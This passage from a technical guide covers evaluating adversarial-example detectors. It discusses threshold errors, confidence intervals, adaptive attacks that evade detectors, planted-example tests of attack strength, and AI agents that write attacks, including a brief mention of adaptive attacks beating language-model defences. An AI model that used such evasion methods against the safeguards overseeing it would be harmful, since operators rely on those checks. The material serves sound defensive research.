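Researchers can find out how much of a low joint rate is due to the detector by running the same attack, with the same budget, on the classifier alone. If the attack still changes only 30% of labels, it is weak. If it changes all of them, the detector also helped keep many labels correct when both were attacked, because the attacker had to use part of the budget to evade it.

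### Thresholds set on the wrong images

A detector can appear to withstand an adaptive attack because it rejects most images, including clean ones. One detector in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* fitted a separate bell curve to the activations of each class and rejected images that lay too far from the centre. It flagged every image from an adaptive attack, however much weight the attacker gave to evasion, but its false positive rate was 77%.

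The detector's threshold was meant to reject only 5% of natural images, but it was set using the same images the curves were fitted to. A fitted curve partly reflects chance patterns in its sample, so those images lie closer to the centre than new ones do. Suppose a bell curve is fitted to the activations of 1,000 images, with 512 numbers per image. Even if the activations do follow a bell curve, the average squared distance from the centre is about 511 for the fitted images and about 1,050 for new natural images. A threshold that rejects 5% of the fitted images would therefore reject nearly all new ones. Fitting each class separately makes the problem worse, because each curve is then fitted to fewer images.

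With the threshold set on held-out images instead, the false positive rate was 4%, and the detection rate for the adaptive attack fell from 100% to 0%.

Lenient thresholds, like those in the attacks on feature squeezing and Defense-GAN, can instead make an attack look better than it is. Researchers can address both problems by measuring the false positive rate on fresh natural images and publishing it beside the attack's success rate. Those images should resemble the ones that users will send, because the rate can depend heavily on the choice of images, as AdvQDet's false alarms on traffic signs show.

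### What a sample of 100 images can show

The attack on the SafetyNet replica succeeded on 98 of 100 images. If the researchers had drawn another 100, the count would probably have differed a little. The usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 98% plus or minus 2.7 points. That range extends above 100%, which is impossible. Wilson's formula works better near the extremes:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

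Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of images and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 98 successes in 100, the interval runs from about 93% to 99%. That is precise enough to show that the replica offered little protection, but not to rank this attack against one that succeeded on 95 of 100.

Smaller samples leave much more room for chance. The stochastic substitute attack on Defense-GAN succeeded on 12 of 15 images, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 93%. An attack that fails on all 100 images could still have a true success rate of almost 4%.

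Bypass rates are often calculated from fewer images than it appears. If researchers attack 100 images and only 30 fool the classifier, a bypass rate of 63% means that 19 of those 30 also evaded the detector. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 46% to 78%.

Measuring a false positive rate also requires a large sample, especially when the rate is low. If a detector rejects 10 of 1,000 natural images, its measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 natural images, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate depends on a single image.

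These intervals reflect only variation from the choice of images, not differences between training runs, between a replica and the original system, or between a good attack and a poor one. If the attack's search gets stuck, testing it on ten thousand images will give a very precise bypass rate that is far too low.

### Making the attack strong enough

Most of the advice on evaluation is about the attack, because a failed attack does not prove that a detector is secure.

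Carlini and Wagner made five recommendations after breaking the ten detectors of 2017:

- Test with a strong iterative attack, not only with quick ones such as the one-step method.
- Show that attackers who know about the detector also fail.
- Report both the false positive rate and the detection rate.
- Use more datasets than MNIST.
- Release the code.

They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the designers had not released theirs, even when asked.

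According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all 13 recent defences that they examined. Their attacks used methods already in the literature and were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried.

One of the 13 was a detector that accepts an image only if random noise leaves its label unchanged but a small adversarial perturbation can change it. Natural images usually pass both checks, and the designers assumed that adversarial examples could not. They tested this assumption with an attack whose loss had four weighted parts, two of which had no usable gradient. Tramèr's group instead made an adversarial example with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the original image for a point close enough to the class boundary to pass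 the second check. This attack cut accuracy to below 1%, and the detector rejected none of the altered images.

Another detector, for speech recognition, transcribes the first half of a recording separately and checks whether the result matches the start of the full transcript. Its designers had tried three adaptive attacks, but one failed on some recordings even with no limit on how much it could change them. Tramèr's group concluded that this attack was flawed. After they corrected how it chose its target for the first half, along with other details, it succeeded every time. The median change was 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels, compared with 41 for a system with no detector.

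An attack can also stop too soon. In its designers' tests, one ensemble of classifiers kept 48% accuracy against PGD, which ran for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, using 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. A different attack on the remaining images brought it to zero. The original 48% mostly reflected an unfinished search, so an evaluation should show that more steps and restarts no longer change the result.

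The attack's loss must also match the attacker's goal, which is an input that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent if optimizing it perfectly could still produce an input that the detector rejects. The original attack on the per-class detectors in *GAT* used such a loss.

Some researchers who publish attacks ask others not to treat them as templates, because for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. The same is true of standard tests such as AutoAttack and orthogonal descent. Defences for language models have also proved weaker than reported. In an October 2025 study of 12 such defences, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the designers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

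### Testing the attack with a planted example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a way to check an attack before trusting its failures. They alter the classifier so that an undetected adversarial example certainly exists, and see whether the attack can find one. For a system with a detector, the test works as follows on each image:

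1. Draw many random points well inside the perturbation budget, and at least one on its edge that the detector accepts.
2. Run all of these points through the classifier up to its last hidden layer.
3. Train a new final layer that gives the original image and the inner points one label and the edge point another. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Run the attack from the original image. It succeeds if it finds any image within the budget that gets the edge point's label and that the detector accepts.

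The test leaves the hidden layers and the detector unchanged, so any masked gradients should remain. The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. Some attacks imitate natural images of another class, so the test also gives them points to copy that lie outside the perturbation budget and that the detector accepts.

An attack that ignores the detector could pass this regular test, because the detector was built for a different task and may hardly ever reject images in the altered one. The inverted test addresses this by swapping the detector's decisions. The planted point is now one that the detector rejects, and the attack must find an image that gets the new label and is rejected. If the detector accepts nearly everything, an attack that ignores it will seldom find such an image, so it will usually fail. To pass both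 tests, an attack must be able to move the detector's score in either direction.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the tests to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. These included the evaluations of all three detectors in the sample: the logit-noise test of Roth and colleagues, the honeypot, and a detector by Yang and colleagues that examines the classifier's internal activations.

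Nobody had independently tested Yang's detector before. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 99%, but their attack targeted only the classifier. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. These scores are consistent with an attack that often changes the label but more often produces an image the detector rejects than one it accepts. Zimmermann's group then wrote an attack that also copied the internal features of a natural image. The new attack scored 0.99 and cut the detector's robust accuracy to below 12%.

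The tests missed two flawed evaluations, both of defences without a detector. In one, the designers misused a sound attack by pushing each image away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the true label, which sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not reveal this because the altered classifier makes no mistakes on the original images.

In the other case, the planted examples were too easy to find. Zimmermann and colleagues check for this by trying random changes within the budget, which succeeded here more than 75% of the time. A high score means little unless the attack does much better than random search.

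A test can also be too hard. Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on the honeypot failed the test, which Zimmermann's group take as a hint that a stronger attack may exist. But the attack had already succeeded on every image at a 5% false positive rate, so there was little left to improve at that threshold. The planted examples may have been harder to find than the real ones. A failed test is therefore a reason to distrust a low success rate, but not a high one.

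### Attacks written by AI systems

In 2020, Tramèr's group wrote that no automated tool would be able to evaluate defences comprehensively, because each attack has to be designed by hand. AI systems that can read a defence's code and write an attack for it are a test of that view. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such systems attack 75 implementations of published defences, including detectors. Of these, 51 use real research code, and 24 are simplified versions from a self-study course.

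The AI system receives the code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within a fixed L∞ budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It counts as breaking a defence if accuracy falls below half its original value, so a classifier that starts at 90% must drop below 45%. The benchmark score is therefore the share of defences broken, not a bypass rate. Carlini and colleagues add that a success is not a definitive break of the published defence, because some of the implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned.

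The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, added results for newer models:

| System | Simplified defences broken | Real-world defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Messy research code caused much of the difficulty. In the earlier version, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated release of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that release doesn't have.

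Gradient masking was another obstacle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real-world defences running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22, but only 11 of its final attacks succeeded. When a gradient existed but pointed in a direction that didn't help the attack, the model never found the right fix.

These scores are a poor guide to what AI systems can do at the end of 2026, because the models are at least a year old. In a related field, *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that designed attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Designers of detectors could also use an AI agent as a cheap extra attacker, since the 2025 attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. But if the agent fails, the designer still has to find out whether the detector withstood the attack or the agent's code was faulty.

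### A complete report

The following example is for an invented detector on CIFAR-10. A report on a detector that monitors sequences of queries would also give the number of queries the system answered. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Item | What the researchers report |
|---|---|
| Classifier | 94.0% accuracy on natural images; code and parameters public |
| Threshold | Set on 5,000 held-out natural images for a 5% false positive rate |
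| Measured false positive rate | 260 of 5,000 other natural images, or 5.2% (4.6% to 5.9%) |
| Attacker | Knows all parameters; accepts any wrong label; L∞ budget of 8/255 |
| Attacks | Weighted sum with five values of λ, selective and orthogonal descent, imitation of natural activations, and a gradient-free search; best result kept for each image |
| Images attacked | 1,000, all correctly labelled and accepted beforehand |
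| Wrong label, accepted | 620 |
| Wrong label, rejected | 330 |
| Right label, accepted | 20 |
| Right label, rejected | 30 |
| Joint success rate | 620 of 1,000, or 62.0% (59% to 65%) |
| Bypass rate | 620 of 950, or 65.3% (62% to 68%) |
| Same attacks on the classifier alone | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Joint success rate at 1% false positives, attacks rerun | 78.0% (75% to 80%) |
| AUC | 0.80 |
| Joint success rate at other budgets | 14% at 2/255, 37% at 4/255, 91% at 16/255, 100% with no limit |
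| Effect of doubling the steps | Joint success rate rises by 0.4 points |
| Tests of the best attack with planted examples | 0.99 regular, 0.97 inverted; random search 0.08 |
| Three retrained detectors | Joint success rates of 60%, 62% and 65% |

This detector gives modest protection. Without it, the attacks fooled the classifier on every image, so the detector accounts for all 380 failed attacks, including the 50 in which the image kept its correct label. The steady rise in success rate with the budget, the small effect of extra steps and the high scores on planted examples suggest that the attacks were working properly. An operator who can tolerate rejecting only 1% of natural images should expect less protection, because the attacks succeeded on 78% of images at that threshold.
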